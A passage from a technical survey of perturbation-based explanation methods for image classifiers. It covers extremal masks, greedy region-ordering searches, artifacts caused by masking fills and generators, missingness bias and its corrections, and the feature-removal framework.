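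The paper includes some failures, in which the map highlights important features but also has bright patches in the background. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute the patches partly to using only a sample of the possible masks, and say noise is a particular problem when objects vary in size. They leave the choice of better masks to future work, and several later methods have taken this up.

RISE is still used despite the computation it requires. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, values it for needing no gradients or model internals, but warns that it usually takes thousands of masks and that random masks may not match realistic regions of tissue. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid as a common reference for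 different kinds of network. If a method designed for one kind of network beats RISE, the study attributes the advantage to the match between that method and the network's structure. Sampling noise and coarse cells could also explain some of the difference, so repeating the comparison with more masks and a finer grid would make that conclusion more reliable.

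## The best mask of a fixed area, from 2019

RISE averages thousands of masks, so its maps are coarse. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method produces a single mask, but the result depends on penalty weights chosen by hand. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) keeps the single mask and replaces the weights with a constraint. The researchers fix the share of the picture that the mask keeps, then search for the mask of that size that gives the highest target score.

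### From penalty weights to a fixed area

The 2017 objective adds a score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. In the invented dog photograph, an area penalty of 0.6 selected the face and body, and a penalty of 1 selected only the face. These values have no meaning outside the formula, and the same penalty can select a small region in one photograph and a large one in another. A fixed area, such as 5% of the picture, means the same thing for every photograph and every network.

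Let a be the share of the picture to keep. The extremal mask for that area is

m(a) = the smooth mask of area a with the highest f(Φ(x, m))

where f is the target score and Φ(x, m) is the masked picture, as before. We can then choose a score f₀ and look for the smallest area that reaches it:

a* = the smallest a for which f(Φ(x, m(a))) is at least f₀

In the dog photograph, the best quarter of the picture is the face, with a score of 0.6, and the best half is the face and body, with 0.8. If f₀ is 0.8, a* is one half. Fong and colleagues set f₀ to the score of the whole picture, and they explain the raw class score instead of the probability.

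This is the preservation game with a fixed area. The paper also defines a deletion version and a hybrid that maximizes the difference between the score with only the region visible and the score with the region removed.

### Sorting the mask values

Gradient descent needs mask values that can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, which makes the area hard to fix. Requiring the values to add up to the right total is not enough, because a mask that half-blurs everything could meet that condition.

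Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target list, in which a fraction 1 − a of the entries are zeros and the rest are ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a mask has five pixels with values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.2, and should keep 40% of the picture. The sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the penalty is 0.22. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the right total but a penalty of 1.2. The penalty pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the others towards 0, while the target score determines which pixels those are.

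This penalty also has a weight, but there is no need to balance it against the score. Fong and colleagues make the weight large enough that the mask's area almost exactly matches the fixed area, and increasing it further has little effect on the mask.

### Smoothing without fading

As in the 2017 method, the search avoids adversarial patterns by optimizing a coarse grid and turning it into a smooth, full-size mask. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The following row shows the problem, using weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5:

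| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before smoothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Max-convolution | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ordinary smoothing divides by the sum of the weights, which is 2, so the one pixel that the mask should keep drops to 0.5 and the network sees it partly blurred. Max-convolution multiplies each value by the weight for its distance and takes the largest product:

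m(u) = max over all v of k(u − v) × m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the mask before smoothing and k is the kernel, the function that gives the weights. Smoothing leaves a value of 1 unchanged. Fong and colleagues prove that the smoothed mask never changes more steeply than the kernel, so in this row it changes by at most 0.5 from one pixel to the next. A true maximum would pass a gradient only to the largest product, so they use a soft version, a weighted average in which the largest product dominates.

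The kernel should be flat near its centre and then decay, but the paper prints it as exp(max(0, z − 1)²/4), where z is the distance from the centre. This grows with distance, reaching about 2.7 at z = 3, where a minus sign in the exponent would give 0.37. The code that Fong and colleagues released in their TorchRay library has the minus sign, but with different constants. In Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the kernel is exp(−2 × max(0, z − 0.5)²), with z in units of 21 pixels, so it stays at 1 for about 10 pixels and falls to 0.61 at 21.

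### The procedure and its cost

1. Choose an area and start with a mask that keeps the whole picture.
2. Turn the coarse grid into a smooth, full-size mask.
3. Blur each pixel according to the mask, as in the 2017 method. To save time, prepare a stack of increasingly blurred copies in advance and interpolate between them.
4. Run the network, subtract the area penalty from the target score, and use a backward pass to find how the result depends on each grid value.
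5. Adjust the grid and return to step 2, for 1,600 steps in all. The weight of the area penalty starts at 300 and doubles after one third and two thirds of the steps.
6. Do the same for each of six areas: 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

That makes about 9,600 forward and 9,600 backward passes for one picture, compared with 300 of each for the 2017 method and 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes for RISE.

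The defaults in Facebook's library need much less computation than the paper's settings and differ in other ways. The function runs 800 steps for a single area of 10%, mirrors the picture at every other step, and raises the penalty weight by 0.35% at each step. The weight therefore ends at about 16 times its starting value, compared with four times in the paper. Anyone who compares a new method with "extremal perturbations" should therefore say which settings they used.

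### Pointing and growing evidence

Like the 2017 masks, an extremal mask has no clear highest point, so for the pointing game Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four small areas and blurred the sum. They used smaller areas for COCO than for VOC because COCO's objects are smaller, so choosing the areas still required some knowledge of the pictures.

| Pointing accuracy (%) | VGG16, VOC | ResNet50, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, COCO |
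|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal masks | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |

Extremal masks scored highest only for VGG16 on VOC. Grad-CAM, which takes one forward and one backward pass, beat them in the other three columns. Their lead over RISE for ResNet50 on VOC is also uncertain, because Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 88.9% for RISE, the same as the extremal masks. The masks depended on what the network had learned, since they changed markedly when Fong and colleagues randomized its weights layer by layer.

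Comparing masks of increasing fixed area shows how the evidence builds up. In one series, masks that kept 5% of the picture showed the fretboard of a banjo or the tusk of an elephant, and masks that kept 20% showed most of the object. For a porcupine, the network gave about 15% of the picture a higher score than the whole picture.

Fong and colleagues tested whether the score rises with the area, using only areas smaller than a*. It did for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that networks usually accumulate evidence monotonically. The test may be easier to pass than it sounds. If it used the six standard areas, every image with an a* of 5% or 10% passed automatically, because it had at most one smaller area and so no two scores to compare.

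### Whether one mask describes all smaller ones

Fong and colleagues argue that a single extremal mask is informative about a family of masks. They reason that if a* is 20%, no mask that keeps less than 20% of the picture can reach the chosen score, because otherwise a* would be smaller.

This follows from the definition only if the search finds the best mask at every area. The search starts from one mask, follows the gradient and can stop at a local optimum. Suppose f₀ is 8 and the search settles on a 10% mask that scores 7, when another 10% mask would score 9. It then moves on to 20%, finds a mask that works, and reports 20% as the smallest sufficient area. A reported a* is therefore evidence that the true value is no larger, but it doesn't prove that smaller masks fail.

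Only six areas are tested, so when a* is reported as 20%, the true value could be as low as just above 10%. The claim also covers only smooth masks with the chosen blur. Carter and colleagues showed that a network can reach high confidence from a very small share of a picture's pixels when those pixels can be scattered.

Even a perfect search would leave out part of the explanation. In the picture with two equally clear seals, it would return only one and not show that the other is also sufficient.

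### Masks over internal channels

The same area constraint works inside a network, where a mask can select feature maps, or channels, instead of pixels. Fong and colleagues applied it to a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels. The mask has one value per channel and multiplies everything in that channel by it, so a value of 0 switches the channel off. They ran 300 steps for each of 21 mask sizes, from one channel to all 528, and looked for the smallest number of channels that preserved the class score, which was 25 in one example.

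Because a list of channel numbers means little to a person, Fong and colleagues generated a picture that activates the selected channels in the same pattern as the original photograph, and compared it with a picture generated from all the channels. The selected channels encode the features that remain in the first picture. They also averaged the masks over all the validation images of a class to find the most important channel for that class. They show two such channels that appear specific to their class, but they judged this by eye and did not measure how often it happens.

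### Adding regions one at a time

Extremal masks need gradients and a separate search for every area. If we divide the picture into a few dozen regions, we can instead put the regions in order of importance, and the order gives a mask of every size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, build the order greedily. They start with nothing visible and keep adding the region that raises a score the most. The score has four parts:

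- confidence, which is high when the network is certain about the visible regions
- effectiveness, which is high when the chosen regions differ from one another
- consistency, which is high when the features of the visible regions match those of the target
- collaboration, which is high when hiding the chosen regions moves the features away from the target

Chen and colleagues state that this score is submodular, meaning that a region never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. If a score is submodular and never falls as regions are added, a classical theorem guarantees that greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Their proof assumes that each added region contributes to the explanation, which we don't know in advance for a given network.

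Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that the guarantee cannot apply to the two-part score at the centre of such methods. For a set of regions R, this score is

F(R) = f(only R visible) + 1 − f(R hidden)

By the formula, a region adds exactly as much to F when we add it first as when we add it last. If its contribution could never rise as the set grows, every region would have to contribute a fixed amount, whatever else was visible. In the dog photograph, with the eight probabilities from the RISE example, adding the face first raises F from 0.1 to 1.3, a gain of 1.2. Adding it after the body raises F from 0.4 to 1.7, a larger gain of 1.3. Adding it last gives 1.2 again.

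Chen, Liang and colleagues, who developed the 2024 method, dropped the claim in a second *Less is More* paper (2025). They now call submodularity an inspiration and judge the search by its results. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) still asserts submodularity and the guarantee, while *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) concedes that interactions between regions may prevent the guarantee from holding. Greedy search can work well without a guarantee, but nobody can then say how far a result is from the best one.

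The 2024 results depended partly on another method's map, which Chen and colleagues used to group small patches into regions. For photographs of birds, they used the map from HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the network's output. Their search raised HSIC's insertion score from 0.684 to 0.726 and improved its deletion score from 0.065 to 0.061. With a plain 7 by 7 grid instead of a map, the search scored 0.690 on insertion, slightly better than HSIC alone, but 0.106 on deletion, which was much worse.

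For misclassified birds, the search did worse with HSIC's map than without it. The highest probability of the correct class at any step averaged 0.25 for HSIC alone, 0.45 for the search with HSIC's map, and 0.52 for a search over a 10 by 10 grid without a map.

### Fewer forward passes

Ordering n regions greedily takes n + (n − 1) + ... + 1 evaluations, or 1,225 for 49 regions. The 2025 method, LIMA, cuts this to 805 by adding two regions at each step, the best remaining one to the front of the order and one of the eight weakest to the back. Chen and colleagues report average improvements of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion over earlier methods. LIMA also divides the picture along its visible boundaries, so it no longer needs another method's map. But it combines the four parts of its score using weights chosen from experience (20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01), which brings back the kind of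 choice the area constraint was meant to remove.

PhaseWin saves more by not rescoring every region at every step. It scores all the remaining regions once, accepts the best, and sorts the others into promising, doubtful and weak. It then rescores only a small window of promising regions until their gains fall off, and starts a new phase with the doubtful ones. These results are for CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions, on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures divided into 50 regions:

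| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.3161 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.6755 | 0.2617 | 1,536 |
| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1388 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.7990 | 0.1625 | 872 |

PhaseWin halves the number of passes but scores slightly lower. The drop was larger for a convolutional version of CLIP, where the insertion score fell from 0.6525 to 0.5981. Both searches beat RISE and HSIC partly because they choose each region by its effect on almost the same quantities that the test measures.

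### Finding a good set before ordering it

Greedy search never reconsiders its first choices, although the best set of eight regions may not contain the best single region. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore look for a good set first. Their main method, TRACE, returns to the problem of the best mask of a fixed size, but needs only black-box access:

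1. Divide the picture into 64 regions and give each the same chance of selection.
2. Draw 32 random masks that keep exactly eight regions, and run the network on each.
3. Take the seven masks with the highest target scores and raise the chances of the regions that appear in them most often.
4. Repeat for five rounds and return the best mask seen.

This tests at most 160 of about 4.4 billion possible masks, and Gu and colleagues do not claim to find the best one. To get a complete order, they rank the eight regions greedily, keep the first few that together reach 80% of the mask's score, and continue with greedy search from there. A simpler alternative, CoPAIR, merges the regions into larger groups and starts from the best group or pair of groups.

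Starting from TRACE raised the insertion score for CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.8431 to 0.8679. A comparison on 100 pictures shows that the choice of starting set matters:

| Starting set for greedy search | Insertion | Deletion | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8386 | 0.1081 | 4,112 |
| Random regions, three runs | 0.8248 to 0.8268 | 0.1285 to 0.1432 | 3,691 to 3,742 |
| Optimized soft masks, three versions | 0.8124 to 0.8210 | 0.1182 to 0.1311 | 3,451 to 3,531 |
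| CoPAIR | 0.8652 | 0.1245 | 3,653 |
| TRACE | 0.8718 | 0.1197 | 3,733 |

Random sets made greedy search worse, so the gain does not come just from skipping the search's early steps. Both new methods also made the deletion score worse, probably because they choose their sets only by how well the visible regions score. Like Fong and colleagues' masks, the soft masks can take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. However, they had only 25 optimization steps, so their poor result is weak evidence about how a search with 1,600 would perform.

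For the same 100 pictures, masks of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict but were far from nested. The four most important regions of a six-region mask shared 43% of their members with the separately found four-region mask, and those of a 16-region mask shared 28%. Across all the sizes tested, the overlap ranged from 28% to 48%, whereas two random sets of four regions would share about 6%. Some of the difference between masks may come from the random sampling, and comparing two runs at the same size would show whether it does.

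Gu and colleagues also used TRACE masks to correct vision-language models that had wrongly answered whether an object was in a picture. Showing the model only the selected regions corrected 255 of 270 errors (94.44%) for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96.00%) for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The best iGOS++ masks, chosen from many sizes, corrected 72.59% and 70.33%. Greedy search corrected over 99% for both models when it could try every size, but it needed about 4,100 forward passes per picture, against roughly 165 for TRACE. These results show that a small part of the picture can lead the model to the right answer, but not what misled it in the whole picture, because the search looks for regions that support the correct answer and doesn't test which hidden regions caused the error.

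## Errors caused by unnatural masked images

All the methods described so far run the network on pictures with parts hidden and attribute any change in the score to the loss of those parts. But masking also adds a fill, an edge and a shape to the picture, and the network may respond to these. The resulting change in the score, called a mask artifact, then appears in the attribution map as if the hidden content had caused it.

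### Evidence that a mask adds

In MathWorks' *Network Visualization Based on Occlusion Sensitivity* (2017), ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a man playing a French horn. When a grey square of 71 by 71 pixels covered part of the horn, the label changed to "notebook", presumably because the square looked like one. When the square covered the man's head, the label stayed "French horn". So the square produced the wrong label only when it also hid evidence for the right one. The full occlusion map marked the horn's valves as the most important part, but it could not separate the drop in the French horn score caused by hiding the valves from any drop caused by the square looking like a notebook.

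The colour of the fill can favour particular classes. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green fill may suggest grass, and so raise the probability the network assigns to animals often photographed on grass, such as giraffes.

A fill can even raise the probability of the class whose evidence it hides. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested a classifier on satellite images. It gave one image a probability of 0.90 for "agricultural land", which rose to 0.99 when a black rectangle covered part of the farmland. An occlusion map would therefore mark the covered farmland as evidence against "agricultural land". Enough farmland remained visible to explain why the probability did not fall, but not why it rose. With most of the image black, the probability was still 0.38.

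The shape of a mask is a third source of evidence. An oval opening in a plain grey field may look like a balloon, regardless of what is visible through it. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) shows that an outline without any texture can be enough for a confident prediction, by adjusting the outline of a plain grey shape until a classifier confidently predicts a chosen class. An ordinary square or circle is unlikely to have such a strong effect by accident, but a search that can choose any outline for the mask could find one that does.

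Masks made of many scattered pieces can cause larger errors than a single patch. In an example from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the car's probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. If these drops were taken as measures of importance, the background would matter more than the car.

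### Grey, black, noise and blur

An ideal fill would remove all the hidden evidence and add none. Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well four fills remove evidence, using 1,000 photographs of birds. They covered each bird along its outline and ran Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on the result:

| Fill over the bird | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None (original picture) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
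| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur left the most evidence of the bird. Grey hid its colours and markings but left its silhouette. The low figure for noise does not show that it is the best fill, because noise can also make a classifier fail by disrupting how it processes the surroundings. Some correct answers should remain even with a perfect fill, since the background can help identify a bird.

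Blur removes fine detail and keeps broad areas of colour. Dabkowski and Gal note that it therefore works badly on pictures such as seashores and mountains, which are mostly made up of such areas. Agarwal and Nguyen took 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures and blurred each one entirely, using the standard deviation of 10 pixels that Fong and Vedaldi had used for their optimized masks. The correct class still had an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess. Blurring part of a picture may not reveal what the network relies on if blurring all of it hardly lowers the score.

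Masking parts of an image with grey patches adds new patterns to it. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with a grey fill on 200 photographs, making 500 masked copies of each. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of the 100,000 copies as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the labels had been spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, these three would have accounted for 0.3%.

Filling masked pixels with black is no more neutral than filling them with grey. Klotz and colleagues point out that a value of zero has no physical meaning in satellite images that record thermal radiation. In medical images, the fill can resemble a clinical finding or its absence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares three fills for medical images: the image's average value, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average of healthy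 images at the same pixel. The measured effect of removing pixels varied with the fill, and there was no clear criterion for choosing one.

### Averaging over plausible replacements

Zintgraf and colleagues avoid relying on a single fill. Their method, prediction difference analysis, estimates what the class probability would be if the contents of a window were unknown. For a class c and a window w, this is

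P(c, w unknown) = sum over possible contents v of P(v, given the surroundings) × P(c, with v in the window)

Contents that fit the surroundings well get more weight. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so they estimate it by sampling:

1. Take a window of 10 by 10 pixels and the patch of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw ten replacements for the window that fit the rest of the patch.
3. Run the network on each altered picture and average the ten class probabilities.
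4. Subtract the base-2 logarithm of the new odds from that of the original odds.
5. Repeat for every window position, and give each pixel the average over the windows that contained it.

If one of the ten replacements happened to look like a notebook, it would affect only a tenth of the average.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared two ways of replacing masked pixels. Marginal sampling copies the same window from other pictures and ignores the surroundings. Conditional sampling draws values that fit the surrounding pixels, using a multivariate normal distribution to model how pixel values in a small patch vary together. With conditional sampling, a pixel counts as important only if it affects the prediction and is hard to predict from its neighbours. The resulting maps were more concentrated on the object. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling also marked pixels that were easy to predict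 from their neighbours.

This second condition can make a feature look unimportant on the map even though the network relies on it. If the network recognises a dog by its fur, for example, the method replaces a window in the middle of the fur with more fur-coloured pixels, and the score hardly changes. The model of the patch is also simple, so it can continue a colour or a gradual change in brightness but is unlikely to produce a convincing eye.

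The method is slow. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 215 × 215 = 46,225 window positions, and taking ten samples at each position requires 462,250 forward passes, compared with 8,000 for a RISE map of ResNet50. One image took an average of 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG.

### Fills from generative models

A generative model trained to complete photographs can produce more realistic contents than a normal distribution. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, built one into a mask search called FIDO:

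1. Give each cell of a 56 by 56 grid a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of random masks from these probabilities, each made up of 0s and 1s.
3. Let the generator fill in the hidden pixels, using the visible ones as context.
4. Run the classifier and adjust the probabilities to raise the log-odds of the class while keeping as little of the picture as possible.
5. Repeat for 300 batches. The final probabilities are the attribution map.

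Processing one picture takes about a minute on a graphics card. The masks contain only 0s and 1s because the generator's input must specify which pixels are missing. When Chang and colleagues combined the generator with Fong and Vedaldi's soft masks, they first had to use a threshold to convert the mask values to 0s and 1s, and the resulting maps depended heavily on the threshold chosen.

They ran FIDO with six fills on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using ResNet as the classifier. CA-GAN is the strongest generator of the six, and the variational autoencoder is an older type that gives less sharp results. Lower is better in both columns:

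| Fill | Localisation error (%) | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1 | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6 | 0.766 |
| Random colour with noise | 50.8 | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7 | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2 | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0 | −0.021 |

CA-GAN has the best crop score but the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps mark small, concentrated regions, which poorly match a box around a whole object. The crop score is more convincing because the test enlarges a crop of the original picture without any fill, so it cannot favour maps made with a particular generator. Filling with the average of nearby pixels takes almost no computation and beats the three older fills on both measures.

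Agarwal and Nguyen used the same generator in three existing methods: the sliding window, LIME, and MP2, their simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's optimized masks. They tested each on ImageNet pictures with its usual fill and with generated content:

| Method | Localisation error (%), usual fill | Localisation error (%), generated | Deletion, usual fill | Deletion, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
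| Sliding window | 41.9 | 38.95 | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05 | 26.55 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4 | 24.03 | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Generated fills improved every score, but the gains in localisation were small. Drawing a box around the entire picture, which needs no attribution map, gives an error of about 39%, and the sliding window was still hardly better. The benefit was clearer outside the object's box, where a 53-pixel window changed the class probability by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with generated content. LIME's maps also varied less between random seeds with the generator, although ordinary LIME was more consistent on many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

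The sliding window used 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions, and each needs its own generated fill. Agarwal and Nguyen quote 0.2 seconds to fill a 512 by 512 image, so one map would take over 14 minutes at that rate. Smaller images should take less time.

A generator can also restore what the mask was meant to remove. When the sliding window covered part of the freight car, the generator completed the car. When this happens, the score falls little, so the hidden part looks unimportant. The result is a reasonable guide to which parts carry information that the rest of the picture lacks, but a poor guide to which pixels the network uses.

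Generators cause a different error when they fill in the background instead of the object. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only a bird and used a generator to fill in the rest of the image, it added feathers and beaks to the background. The generator had learned to fill holes from their surroundings, and the bird was all it had to copy from. The extra beaks may raise the score and make the visible region seem more sufficient than it is, so Agarwal and Nguyen recommend using generators only to remove regions.

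Chang and colleagues chose the preservation game because the deletion game produced more artifacts. A mask can lower the score of one class by raising any of the other 999, whereas it is harder to raise one chosen class by accident. Both arguments are sound, so either game can produce artifacts even with a generated fill.

### Newer generators

Better generators have brought new problems. Many current ones use latent diffusion, which compresses the picture into a smaller code, fills the gap in that code and decodes all of it back into pixels. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that the decoder also changes pixels outside the mask. Encoding and decoding real pictures, without filling anything in, gave errors with a similar spatial pattern. These changes alter the part of the picture that the experiment is supposed to keep. Copying the original pixels back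 outside the mask fixes this, but may leave a faint edge where they meet the generated ones.

The filled area can still affect the network in ways that ordinary content would not. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) examines this in vision-language models that write captions. Flaws in the generated content mainly affected the deeper layers of the vision encoder and shifted the model's attention in a pattern that matched the filled regions. Captions were more stable when the generated content was closer to the original.

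Scattered masks also cause problems when a generator fills in the masked pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion and finds that it has to fill whole patches. Filling isolated pixels is unlike anything in the generator's training and gave worse results, especially for convolutional networks.

Repeating an experiment with a different generator helps to show whether the result depends on the first one. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to find out which ones shape people's and models' descriptions. The main experiment used Nano Banana 2, a diffusion model, and the check recreated every altered picture with MAT, an older type of generator. In both cases, the main finding was that the models relied more than people did on an object's size and central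 position, and less on whether it was a person. A flaw in only one generator is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but both may share a bias, such as filling gaps with the most common kind of background.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how masking distorts a classifier's predictions, an effect they call missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet images.

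A convolutional network needs removed regions to be filled with some pixel values. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token that records its content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could delete the tokens for hidden patches without filling them in. For ResNet-50, they painted the same patches black.

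When half of each image was removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which suggests that the masking caused the changes, rather than the lost content. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original ones. When the transformer's prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

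Other fill colours gave ResNet-50 much the same bias as black. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly identify fully blurred pictures, so some of the improvement came from evidence the blur had not removed. Very large patches also reduced the bias, and irregular segments did not remove it. VGG-16, Inception-v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes were biased too.

Deleting tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues painted patches black for the transformer as well, it was still much less biased than ResNet-50, though more biased than when they deleted the tokens.

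To test how the bias from masking affects explanations, one study made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random maps would. For the transformer, they agreed perfectly, but only because the masked tokens were deleted and there was no fill colour to change, so this agreement does not show that the maps were right.

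Jain and colleagues then removed the patches that each map ranked highest. ResNet-50's predictions changed about as fast with random maps as with its own LIME maps, while the transformer's changed fastest with its own maps. The ResNet-50 result does not prove that its maps were worthless, since black patches disturb the network wherever they are placed. Masks optimized by Fong and Vedaldi's method did no better than random on ResNet-50, but Jain and colleagues used a black fill, and Fong and Vedaldi had chosen blur to avoid this kind of problem.

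Deleting tokens works for masks that keep or remove whole patches, but not for the soft masks in RISE or masks that an optimizer adjusts gradually, because a token is either present or absent.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proposes layer masking, which keeps a convolutional network from processing the masked regions. To measure how much a mask's shape reveals, it compares masks that follow an object's outline with masks broken into pieces. If the outline reveals nothing, accuracy should be much lower when the mask covers the whole object than when it is broken up. With black or grey fills, the difference was small for classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks. For some classes, such as T-shirts, the network could do better with the object-shaped mask. The results depended least on the mask's shape when layer masking was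 used.

Transformers are not immune when the fill is black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a vision transformer trained to find tumours in brain scans. In one scan it correctly answered "tumor", but blacking out irrelevant areas changed the answer to "healthy" although the tumour remained visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class for masked and for whole pictures:

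bias = sum over classes of q × log(q/p)

where q is the share of masked pictures that get the class and p is the share of whole pictures. If the network calls half of the whole scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. A bias of 0 means only that the totals match. If the network swapped the labels of ten healthy scans and ten scans with tumours, the measure would not change.

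### Training on masked images

If masked images confuse a network because it has never seen any, training it on some should help. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random. The retrained network kept its original predictions much longer as patches were removed, and its LIME maps were clearly better than random ones. Training the transformer in the same way, but with tokens deleted, made little difference. Training ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four GPUs.

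However, the retrained network has different weights from the original and may rely on different evidence. Fong and Vedaldi (2019) found signs of this in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*. They trained networks on pairs of pictures, one whole and one with random squares replaced by the average colour. When each cell of a 4 by 4 grid was hidden half of the time, ResNet50's accuracy on whole pictures rose from 76.40% to 77.02%, while AlexNet's fell from 57.34% to 56.59%.

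Training with hidden squares also changed the maps. In a photograph of a man in a suit, the ordinary ResNet50 responded to the man's gaze and elbow, while the retrained network responded to the tie. More generally, the retrained network's maps covered more of the object. Fong and Vedaldi chose examples in which only the retrained network was right, so the contrast may be smaller in other pictures. A map that highlights the tie does little to explain why the ordinary network got the suit wrong. This is not a problem if people use the retrained network itself, because the map then explains the network that makes the decisions.

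The masks used in training also have to be independent of the class, or the classifier can learn to identify the class from the mask itself, as L2X's predictor did. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) warns of the same problem with retraining. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) disrupts such cues by opening an extra window at a random place in each mask. On handwritten digits, these windows cut the accuracy of a classifier trained without them from about 99% to about 33% for some digits. Training with the windows from the start kept average accuracy above 93% for every digit.

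Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its output instead. Their method, MCal, takes the list of raw class scores z for a masked picture and computes

corrected scores = W × z + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. They fit W and b so that the corrected answer for a masked picture matches the network's answer for the whole picture. A separate correction for each share of hidden patches works better than a single one. With two classes there are only six numbers to fit, but with 1,000 classes there are about a million, so the correction may fit its training examples and fail on others.

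MCal reduced the bias and often did better than retraining, but retraining did best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007. On those scans, LIME's top-ranked patches also became better at maintaining the prediction on their own.

Because the correction is fitted to whole-picture answers, it may hide some real effects of removing evidence along with the artifacts. For example, if a mask hides the entire tumour, the network should become less confident that there is one, but the fitting still rewards the answer "tumour". The correction also uses only the class scores, so it cannot distinguish a grey square that resembles a notebook from a real notebook that produces the same scores.

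## One framework for removal methods, from 2020

Two methods can use the same network, picture and fill and still produce different maps. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, account for this by breaking every removal method down into three choices:

- how to remove parts of the input, which determines the network's output F(S) when only the parts in a set S are visible
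- which behaviour to watch, which turns F(S) into a single number u(S), such as the probability of one class
- how to summarise the values of u, either as a number for each part or as one selected set

A picture with d regions has 2^d possible sets of visible regions, so u amounts to a list of 2^d numbers, and an explanation summarizes that list.

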